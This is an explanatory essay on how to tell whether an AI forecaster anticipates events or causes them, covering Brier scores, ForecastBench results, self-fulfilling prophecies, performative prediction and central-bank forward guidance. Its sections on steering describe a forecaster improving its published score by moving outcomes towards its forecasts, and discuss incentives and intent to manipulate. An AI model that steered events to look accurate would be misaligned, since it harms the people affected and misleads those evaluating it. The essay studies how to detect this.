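# How to tell whether an AI forecaster anticipates events or brings them about

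## What AI forecasters do now, and how a forecast can change the event it describes

An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities or values for future events, such as the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month or the number of cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Most are language models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, running inside software that has them search for news, split a question into parts and combine several estimates into one. People trade on the forecasts and consult them before making decisions, and these actions can change the events being forecast. A long run of correct forecasts may therefore mean that the system anticipated events, but it may also mean that the forecasts, or the people behind them, helped bring the events about.

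### How evaluators score a forecast

A single probability forecast is hard to mark right or wrong, since rain doesn't disprove a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives the formula as b = (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Evaluators average the scores over all the questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question averages 0.25.

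A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions end in No, so somebody who answered 30 per cent to all of them would be well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A better score requires telling likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration and the Brier score both compare probabilities with outcomes, regardless of how the outcomes came about.

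### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The usual human standard for AI forecasters is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for someone with a consistently good record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, compares AI systems with superforecasters. When it launched, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that leading models such as Claude 3.5 only roughly matched the median forecast of the general public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger later reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, modestly worse than the superforecasters' score.

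That gap had more or less closed by July 2026, when the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from a firm called Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent, still too high to rule out equality. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores on the benchmark's index, where 100 means being completely confident and right every time, and 50 means giving a probability of 50 per cent on every question. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, an ordinary human forecast 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61. Even the leaders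 are far from perfect, since a forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9 per cent to each of a list of events that all then happened.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates statistically from them to today's questions, which becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error also overlap heavily. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that "parity" here means matching a July 2024 snapshot of individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise. The company also suspected the AI systems of copying prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and in a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, the AI system only matched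 the market and reported relying heavily on market trackers.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the baseline is sound, and the institute concedes most of it. The better evidence comes from contests where humans and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In early 2026, Metaculus set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The bots' score relative to the humans was −1.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave 70 per cent to the outcome that occurred on a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it 57 per cent, and −1.25 would mean that they gave it 69. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports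 that the gap narrowed further to −0.26, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The best AI forecasters are about level with the best humans on questions that resolve within months, though it is not yet clear whether they are better. These scores probably owe little to forecasts influencing events, because few people could have read a bot's tournament entry and acted on it before the event. A forecaster with an audience could have more influence on the events it predicts.

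### Four routes from forecast to outcome

A published forecast can change the event it describes in four ways: people change their plans, markets reprice, an institution applies a rule to the forecast, or the forecaster or its owner acts on it. The clearest cases predate AI forecasters, and several come from the collection *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*.

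In the autumn of 2016, most election forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton. Days before the election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win was a factor in his decision to send the letter. Nobody knows how many votes the letter changed, but if it changed enough, confidence in a Clinton win helped prevent one by influencing Comey's decision.

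A poll can move a betting market even if its data are made up. In 2017 an unknown organization called Delphi Analytica released a poll, which it may well have made up, showing the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, a share that would pay a dollar if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. That fall would have been the outcome itself if the forecast had been about the share price, but it could affect the election only through people who saw it and responded. Kid Rock soon promised to take a "hard look" at running, though how much the poll influenced him is a guess.

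Rules can tie an outcome more closely to its forecast. Metaculus has hosted "self-resolving" questions, whose official answer depends at least partly on what users forecast, and a reader of the collection recalls at least one case of manipulation. Those questions are a game, but central banks also use forecasts when they set interest rates. *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank missed quarterly GDP by 0.22 percentage points on average, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists. Interest rates respond to expected growth and also affect growth, so a model whose output entered the rate decision would affect the growth it was predicting.

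Finally, forecasters can bring about the event themselves. The hedge fund Third Point has made a practice of betting on the recovery of troubled companies by buying into them, then returning them to profit by replacing their managers. Bettors could also cause harm this way. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reported that some markets take bets on wildfires, which one bettor could start with a match. Some AI forecasting firms also trade on their own forecasts, which gives them a stake in the outcome but is not evidence that they have done anything to influence it.

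### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

A forecast can influence events in ways that make it more or less accurate. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the classic account of forecasts that become more accurate this way, describes an imaginary solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start but changes behaviour in a way that makes it come true. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton also saw how a self-fulfilling prophecy affects a track record, since the prophet will "cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

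An epidemic warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed projection put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015. The actual total was far lower. The projection assumed no further intervention, and commentators later credited it as a "call to arms" that helped to set off the international response. The final case count cannot show how much of the error came from that response and how much from an exaggerated growth rate. Merton called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". Someone who only compared forecasts with outcomes would count the Ebola projection as a failure and the bank rumour as a success, although the rumour was false when it began and the projection may have saved lives.

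Merton's work raised the question of whether a forecaster who expects the public to react can still publish a correct forecast. Adjusting the forecast for the reaction changes the reaction, which seems to require another adjustment, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, showed that this regress can stop. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the argument. Let P be the public forecast and R(P) the result once people have reacted to it. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of R, a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. If R is bounded and continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such value.

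A made-up example shows what the theorem does and does not guarantee. Suppose that a bank has a 0.2 chance of failing if the forecaster publishes nothing, and that publishing a probability P raises the chance to 0.2 + 0.5P. Publishing 0.2 makes the true chance 0.3, and publishing 0.3 makes it 0.35. If the forecaster keeps correcting the forecast this way, it converges to 0.4, which matches the true chance once published. That forecast is accurate, but publishing it doubles the bank's chance of failing from 0.2 to 0.4. There can also be more than one fixed point. In an election, at least one self-confirming prediction leaves the winner unchanged, but another may elect the candidate who would have lost without a published prediction.

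Finding a fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. The forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera doubts that forecasters could ever learn so much. In Palacio-Vera's own model, when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully believed public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was available. Accuracy is then poor evidence of foresight, because the outcome is mostly caused by people believing the forecast.

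To allow for its own influence, an AI system has to predict what will happen if its forecast becomes public, which is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters at this kind of task.

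### Why the question matters more now

Few institutions ever commissioned expert forecasts, because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In July 2026 Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system from the firm FutureSearch how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent after five minutes, for $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. At that price a business can request a forecast for every project, and a campaign can do so for every advertisement. When many of them consult a few similar systems, they may receive much the same number and react to it together.

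Forecast probabilities are also reaching people who never asked for a forecast. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reported a deal to put probabilities from the prediction market Kalshi into the Weather Channel app. These probabilities are market prices, but AI systems now help to set such prices. One founder, for example, told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Showing people these probabilities might change their plans, though it won't change the weather.

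It is uncertain how much weight the public will give to AI forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI could make probabilistic forecasting a tool for everyone, because it can explain its reasoning and explore alternatives faster than any human panel can. Alexander is more pessimistic and notes that people already ignore the capable AI advisers on their phones. A forecast can't influence events if everybody ignores it. But forecasters earn trust by being accurate, and a system that matches the best humans has a stronger claim to be believed than its predecessors had. The record that makes it worth consulting therefore also gives its next forecast more power to change what happens.

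## Define what is being measured: accuracy with and without influence

A forecaster with an audience has two levels of accuracy, one with its influence on events and one without. An evaluator needs to define both before running any test, because a forecaster can do very well on one and badly on the other.

### Published and withheld scores

Suppose a forecaster gives a fixed probability f, such as 0.9, that the answer to a yes-or-no question will be yes. Y(1) is the outcome if the forecaster publishes f, and Y(0) is the outcome if f is withheld, meaning that nobody who could act on it ever sees it. Each outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A hedge fund that keeps a forecast secret but trades on it has not withheld it, since the trades could also change the outcome. The published score is the Brier score with publication, the average of (f − Y(1))² over many questions, and the withheld score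 is the average of (f − Y(0))² over the same questions. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so any difference between the scores comes from a change in the outcomes.

The withheld score minus the published score is the improvement due to publication. If an event has probability q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is f² + q(1 − 2f). If the event has probability q₁ when the forecast is published and q₀ when it is withheld, the expected difference between the scores is (2f − 1)(q₁ − q₀). Publication therefore improves the expected score if f is above 0.5 and publishing makes the event more likely, or if f is below 0.5 and publishing makes it less likely. When f is 0.5, even a large influence leaves the score unchanged.

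The difference in scores can therefore mislead on its own. In the bank example, publishing the correct forecast of 0.4 doubled the chance of failure from 0.2. The forecast's expected score was 0.24 if published and 0.20 if withheld, because an event with a probability of 0.4 is harder to predict than one with a probability of 0.2. Someone who looked only at the scores would think that publication had made the forecaster less accurate, and would miss the harm to the bank. It is safer to report the change in probability, q₁ − q₀, alongside the scores, separately for each group of questions, since opposite effects can cancel in an average.

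The main difficulty is that nobody sees how the same question turns out both with and without a published forecast, just as nobody sees how the same patient fares both with and without a drug. Comparing events that received high forecasts with events that received low ones doesn't solve the problem. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences* that the two groups would usually turn out differently anyway, because the forecaster looked at the events when choosing its numbers. They therefore propose assigning predictions at random.

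The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the outcome. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, distinguish predictions that change an event from predictions that change only how people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder exercises that teach the pupil more, or may mark the same work more generously. Similarly, a respected forecast could sway whoever decides how an ambiguous question resolved. If Y is the official resolution, a forecast can affect its own score either by changing the event or by changing how people judge it.

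A prediction can influence events without changing the forecaster's accuracy score. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a coma patient who dies after doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. If the patient would otherwise have recovered, the prediction changed the outcome, which Mertens calls "transformative" self-fulfilment. If the patient would have died anyway, the self-fulfilment is only "operative", because the prediction led to the death but Y(1) and Y(0) are the same. The prediction's role in the death may still matter a great deal to the family, but it does not inflate the doctors' accuracy.

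### Two forecasters with the same record

Suppose that forecaster A assigns probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1 to events that truly have those probabilities, and doesn't influence them. Forecaster B assigns the same two probabilities to events that would otherwise be 50-50, and publishing each forecast moves the event to the stated probability. When A forecasts 0.9, the score is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A's forecasts of 0.1 have the same expected score, as do B's published forecasts. If B's forecasts stayed private, the events would remain 50-50, and the expected score would be 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41.

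| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated when published | Yes | Yes |
| Published score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Withheld score | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Improvement from publication | 0 | 0.32 |

B's withheld score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. B could have chosen between 0.9 and 0.1 by tossing a coin. Yet nobody can tell A from B using any statistic calculated from the published forecasts and their outcomes, even with a longer record.

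Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and publishing a forecast of 0.9 raises the chance to 0.9, the published score is 0.09 and the withheld score is 0.25. The withheld score may be unfair, because it tests the forecast against what would happen without publication. If the forecaster knew what effect publication would have, 0.9 was the right forecast of what would happen after it. A fairer test would ask for two forecasts, one assuming publication and one assuming none, and score each against the matching outcome.

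*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops the related idea of asking for forecasts conditional on what people do in response. In its simplified Covid example, an outbreak is certain if officials do nothing and impossible if they act, and they act if the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 0.5. Any forecast above 0.5 is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low. No single published probability can be correct, but a pair of conditional forecasts can be, with a probability of 1 if officials do nothing and 0 if they act. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the officials' action.

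### Learning and steering

Machine-learning researchers study such problems under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the basic framework. Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes once someone deploys the model. If predictions have no influence, D(θ) is the same for every model.

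Write Risk(θ, D) for the model's average loss on data from a distribution D. The model's performative risk is PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that follow from its own deployment. For a public forecaster whose loss is the Brier score, this is the published score. If φ is some other model that was in use before, the performative risk splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

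A developer can reduce Risk(θ, D(φ)) by learning the world's current patterns. The part in brackets is the change in loss that deploying the new model causes, and a developer can reduce it by moving the population towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. If φ stands for publishing nothing, Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the withheld score. Forecaster A's 0.09 then comes entirely from learning, and forecaster B's 0.09 is a withheld score of 0.41 minus 0.32 from steering.

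A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that follow from its deployment. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data its own deployment would produce. Forecaster B is stable, because 0.9 is the best possible forecast for events that now happen 90 per cent of the time. But if publication moved the probability of an event to whatever number B forecast, B would not be optimal, because it could make every event certain and earn a perfect score by forecasting only 0 or 1. Rewarding the published score alone would therefore favour more extreme forecasts and more influence.

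Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. An evaluator can test whether another model would better fit the data that the current model produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that certifying optimality would require knowing how every alternative model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is suitably smooth and curved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, since the data never give a reason to change the model.

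How much a forecaster can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's power over a population U as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of actions open to the firm, z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. The sum runs over everyone in U. Performative power is the largest average change that the firm could cause, so the measured effect of any one action gives a lower limit. If the units are events and the distance is the change in probability, forecaster B's power is at least 0.4.

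Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a suitably smooth loss, a firm's possible gain from steering is at most a constant times its power, so a firm with no power can gain only by learning. In their model of firms competing for users, each firm's power falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. This is only partly reassuring about AI forecasters, because if several systems publish nearly the same number, removing any one of them might change little even though together they could influence the public a great deal.

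### What calibration can still prove

Calibration is weak evidence of skill, and equally weak evidence that a forecaster has left events alone. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that one can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts affect the outcomes. An algorithm repeatedly makes a forecast, observes the outcome and chooses its next forecast to offset its past errors, without needing a theory of how people react. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules that the algorithm used along the way. With standard algorithms, this forecaster's calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes observed. The outcomes must lie within a fixed range, but they may jump in response to a small change in the forecast, which Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem did not allow.

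Perdomo then shows that a forecaster with such calibration can still predict poorly. Suppose that an event's true chance is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is 0.5 or lower, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No forecast matches the true chance. But a forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and the two numbers are so close that no reasonable test of calibration would distinguish them. Its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes and score about 0.25, which is about the worst possible score in this setting. A forecaster that always said 0, or always said 1, would have scored 0.01.

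In that example, the lack of skill shows in the poor Brier score, but Forecaster B is calibrated and also has a good score. So a forecaster whose published record is calibrated may have had no influence on events or a great deal. Perdomo's guarantee depends on a long run of feedback from a public that keeps reacting in the same way, so a forecaster with a few hundred resolved questions won't necessarily be calibrated.

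Calibration is much more informative if an evaluator can check it both with and without publication. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a medical model meant to guide treatment is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed outcomes. Either doctors treat patients as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect. Likewise, if events that a forecaster puts at 90 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time whether or not it publishes, publication has no average effect on them. Forecaster A would pass this test, unlike forecaster B.

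### Do self-fulfilling errors leave a trace?

People usually discover that a forecasting method is faulty when its forecasts turn out wrong. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions remove this warning, producing "errors without error signals". They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots from software that a bug has made almost random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the predictions seem correct and the captain has reason to trust the software more the following month. Captain Rotation changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many, finds no more crime there than elsewhere, and realises that something is wrong. Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from the hotspots and also sees the predictions fail.

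The argument is convincing for Captain Deployment's own records, but it is less general than it looks. Publishing a forecast can move an event's probability too little or too far to match the forecast. If forecaster B gives 50-50 events a probability of 0.9 and publication raises their probability only to 0.7, they will happen 70 per cent of the time, and anyone who checks B's calibration will notice. Influence hides the error completely only if, on average, it moves the probability of events exactly to the forecast. Perdomo's result partly restores the argument, because a forecaster that keeps learning from published outcomes can correct its miscalibration without acquiring any foresight.

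We can also detect influence when it makes a previously accurate forecast wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts treating only those who a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it would have helped. Those people die sooner than the model predicted. If the model was calibrated before, it no longer is. Yet its discrimination, its ability to rank patients by risk, improves because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. Medical researchers check discrimination far more often than calibration, so they could easily mistake the harm for a success.

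The captains could also have found the bug by comparing results, since Captain Rotation's precinct serves as a control group for Captain Deployment's. King and Mertens accept that control groups can reveal self-fulfilling predictions, but reply that people often need to act before anyone can run a proper study. That is a serious obstacle in a bank run or an epidemic, but less so for an AI forecaster that answers thousands of routine questions, because its developer can keep some of the answers private. Where nobody planned a comparison, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite one. These cases help, but doctors may have persisted with patients who showed signs of recovery and would have done better anyway.

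### Effect, gain and aim

Showing that a forecast changed an outcome does not show that the forecaster benefited, let alone that it intended the change. The captains' faulty software affected recorded crime, and Captain Deployment's results improved its makers' reputation. But the software was producing random numbers, so it could not have intended any effect.

The effect is the difference between Y(1) and Y(0). Whether the forecaster gains from this effect depends on its rewards, which might be a better score, trading profits or more customers. The Ebola projection of 2014 may have had a large effect while making its authors look wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives separately from intent and notes that incentives depend on power, since a system that can barely influence people has little reason to try. A forecaster with an incentive to steer events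 may never have done so.

A forecaster's aim is the hardest of these to establish. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal account, in which an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that gave it a reason to choose its policy. A forecaster that merely allowed for its own influence would not meet that standard. Two forecasters might both publish a 0.4 chance that the bank fails, one because that will be the true chance after publication and the other because it wants the bank to fail. Their aims would be easier to tell apart if several forecasts could each come true and each forecaster had to choose among them.

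A forecaster can also end up steering events without anyone planning it. If a company tests several versions in public and keeps the one with the best score, it may unknowingly select the most influential version. Someone is still responsible for that influence. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that predictions which steer the world place new responsibilities on developers, deployers and regulators.

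### When influence is welcome

People often commission a forecast so that they can change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Mertens goes further and says that the purpose of diagnostic and prognostic tests is to help prevent the bad outcomes they predict. A woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, may have a double mastectomy to keep the prediction from coming true. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help.

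Success of this kind worsens the published score. Suppose a school's system correctly gives certain pupils a 0.8 chance of dropping out, and extra help halves that chance to 0.4. The withheld score is 0.16, but the published score is worse, at 0.40. A school that judged the system on its published score might scrap it, even though the system correctly identified the pupils who needed help and half of those who would have dropped out now stay.

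Self-fulfilling influence can be welcome too, as when a patient feels better because a doctor said a pill would work. An effect is good or bad depending on how people fare with the forecast compared with how they would have fared without it, and neither score measures that. Only the withheld score shows whether the school's system could identify which pupils were in trouble.

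## Tell apart information, commitment and shared news

Comparing published and withheld scores shows whether publication made a forecaster more accurate, but not how. Economists face a similar problem when they study central banks. An announcement about interest rates may give the public new information about the economy, commit the bank to an action, or merely follow news that is already public.

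### Forward guidance

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target for the federal funds rate, the rate that banks pay to borrow overnight. The cost of a mortgage depends more on long-term rates, which depend partly on what investors expect the committee to do. The Fed can therefore affect borrowing today by talking about its later decisions. *What is forward guidance?* (2023), from the think tank Brookings, quotes former Fed chair Ben Bernanke's joke that monetary policy is 98 per cent talk and 2 per cent action. It defines forward guidance as public communication about the likely future path of short-term rates.

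Listeners may hear a commitment in such statements that the speaker did not intend. In August 2003 the Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, wanted investors to stop expecting a rate rise, and proposed saying that low rates could continue "for a considerable period". Eight of the 18 committee members present wanted to drop the phrase. Greenspan assured one sceptic that its definition was "very flexible", but the next day's *Wall Street Journal* headline called it a "Surprise Commitment".

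### The oracle and Odysseus

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, gave names to the two readings. Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response but promises nothing. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a future action, as Odysseus committed himself to staying on his ship by having his crew tie him to the mast. These two invented sentences show the difference:

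- Delphic: "We expect the economy to stay weak, so rates will probably stay near zero until late 2014."
- Odyssean: "We will keep rates near zero until late 2014, even if the economy recovers sooner."

Both sentences lead people to expect low rates, but they should change expectations about the economy in opposite directions. Someone who learns from the Delphic sentence that the bank is pessimistic about the economy should expect higher unemployment and lower inflation. In the Odyssean sentence, the bank promises to keep rates low even after a recovery begins, so anyone who believes the promise should expect lower unemployment and higher inflation.

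In January 2012 the FOMC said that it expected exceptionally low rates until "late 2014", which could be read as a forecast or as a commitment. A paper co-written by Charles Evans, who attended the committee's meetings, used only information available to the public. It found that between 1994 and 2007, when an announcement unexpectedly raised the expected path of rates, private forecasters tended to lower their unemployment forecasts. Tighter policy alone should have raised those forecasts. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, explain that strong demand both reduces unemployment and leads the Fed to raise rates, so an announcement can reveal good news and tighter policy together. Other economists dispute that the public learned the good news from the Fed.

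An Odyssean promise works only if people believe it, and they have reason to doubt it. By the time the economy is recovering, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank would rather raise rates to control inflation than keep them low as promised. Only its reputation holds it to the promise. Explicit conditions at least let outsiders check whether the bank is keeping its word. In December 2012, for example, the FOMC said it would not raise rates while unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, as long as inflation stayed under control.

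### Three sources of a surprise

An announcement that exactly matches what the market expected gives nobody a reason to change their mind, so economists study the surprise, which is the difference between the actual and the expected interest rate. Jarociński and Karadi (2025) show in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks* that this surprise has three parts.

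Let x be the bank's view of the economy, such as the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and let x' be the market's view. The bank follows a rule that raises its rate by a percentage points for each unit of x. It may also depart from the rule by an amount e, for reasons unrelated to the economy. The market thinks that the rule's response is a', and expects no departure. If we measure rates from their normal level, then

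actual rate = ax + e

expected rate = a'x'

Subtracting one from the other gives

surprise = ax − a'x' + e

Adding and subtracting ax' leaves the total unchanged, but lets us regroup it:

surprise = a(x − x') + (a − a')x' + e

The term a(x − x') is an information gap that arises when the bank and the market disagree about the economy. The term (a − a')x' arises when the market misreads the bank's rule and so misjudges how strongly the bank will respond to news, even if both have seen the same news. The remaining term, e, is the bank's departure from the rule. The slides *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012) distinguish Delphic guidance, in which the bank forecasts the economy and its own usual response under the rule, from Odyssean guidance, in which it promises future departures from the rule.

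Suppose the bank thinks output is 2 per cent above normal and the market thinks it is 1 per cent above. The bank raises its rate by a = 0.5 points for each per cent of output above normal, but the market believes a is 0.25. The bank also adds a departure of 0.25 points from its rule. The actual rate is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 = 1.25 points above normal, while the market expected 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Of the 1-point surprise, 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 comes from the information gap, (0.5 − 0.25) × 1 = 0.25 from the misread rule and 0.25 from the departure.

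This split is partly a matter of convention. Adding and subtracting a'x instead of ax' gives a'(x − x') + (a − a')x + e. With the same numbers, the information gap now contributes 0.25 and the misread rule 0.5. The difference between the two versions is (a − a')(x − x') = 0.25, which arises because the market was wrong about both the economy and the rule. Anyone who reports how much of a surprise was information should therefore state which version they used.

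You can't tell what caused a surprise from its size, because any one of the three terms could account for all of it. Economists therefore look for other evidence, such as share prices. Jarociński and Karadi (2020) found in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* that share prices fall after a surprise tightening but rise along with interest rates when the bank reveals good news.

To apply the decomposition to an AI forecaster, suppose an investment fund's AI gives a merger a 0.8 chance of shareholder approval, when the public expected it to give 0.6.

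| Term | Central bank | The fund and its AI |
|---|---|---|
| a(x − x') | The bank sees a stronger economy than the market does | Private insight: the AI has found support for the merger that the public missed |
| (a − a')x' | The bank responds more strongly to known conditions than the market expects | Misread rule: the public has the same evidence, but underestimates how far it will move the AI's forecast or how many shares it will lead the fund to buy |
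| e | The bank raises its rate for unrelated reasons | Independent push: the fund buys shares and votes for the merger for reasons of its own |

If shareholders approve the merger, the forecast looks equally good in every row, but only private insight shows that the AI understood the shareholders better than the public did. The decomposition also leaves out whatever the public already expected. If the AI had said 0.6, there would have been no surprise to explain, and it could have made a good forecast from the same news as everybody else.

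### Where the comparison breaks down

A Delphic forecast can change events even though it only gives information. Campbell, Evans and colleagues expected such forecasts to improve the economy by reducing uncertainty, and the Federal Reserve's *What is forward guidance* explains that people use guidance when deciding what to spend and invest. The same forecast can contain both insight and influence. Suppose the public gives a bank a 0.1 chance of failing, but an AI has found losses in its accounts that make the true chance 0.5. The AI publishes a forecast of 0.8, depositors withdraw their money, and the true chance rises to 0.8. Of the 0.7 difference between the forecast and the public's belief, 0.4 is insight and 0.3 is influence.

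People may change their behaviour because of a forecast they haven't seen. In the experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take a box either alone or with a guaranteed dollar. The box's contents depended on an earlier prediction of their choice. Participants didn't know the prediction and could no longer change it, so giving up the dollar could not improve what was in the box. Yet they gave it up more often when they believed that an AI had made the prediction than when a random system had. With repeated exposure, their changing behaviour also altered how accurate the AI appeared. An evaluator who hides a forecast may therefore also need to hide its existence.

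Unlike most forecasters, central banks control some of what they forecast. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), the median projection of FOMC members in June was for a federal funds rate of 3.8 per cent at the end of the year and economic growth of 2.2 per cent. By late October the committee had raised its target range from 3.5–3.75 per cent to 3.75–4 per cent, close to the projection. Growth was faster than projected, at 2.4 per cent in the first half of the year and apparently faster still in the third quarter, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). So far, the projection for the interest rate, which the committee sets, had been more accurate than the one for growth.

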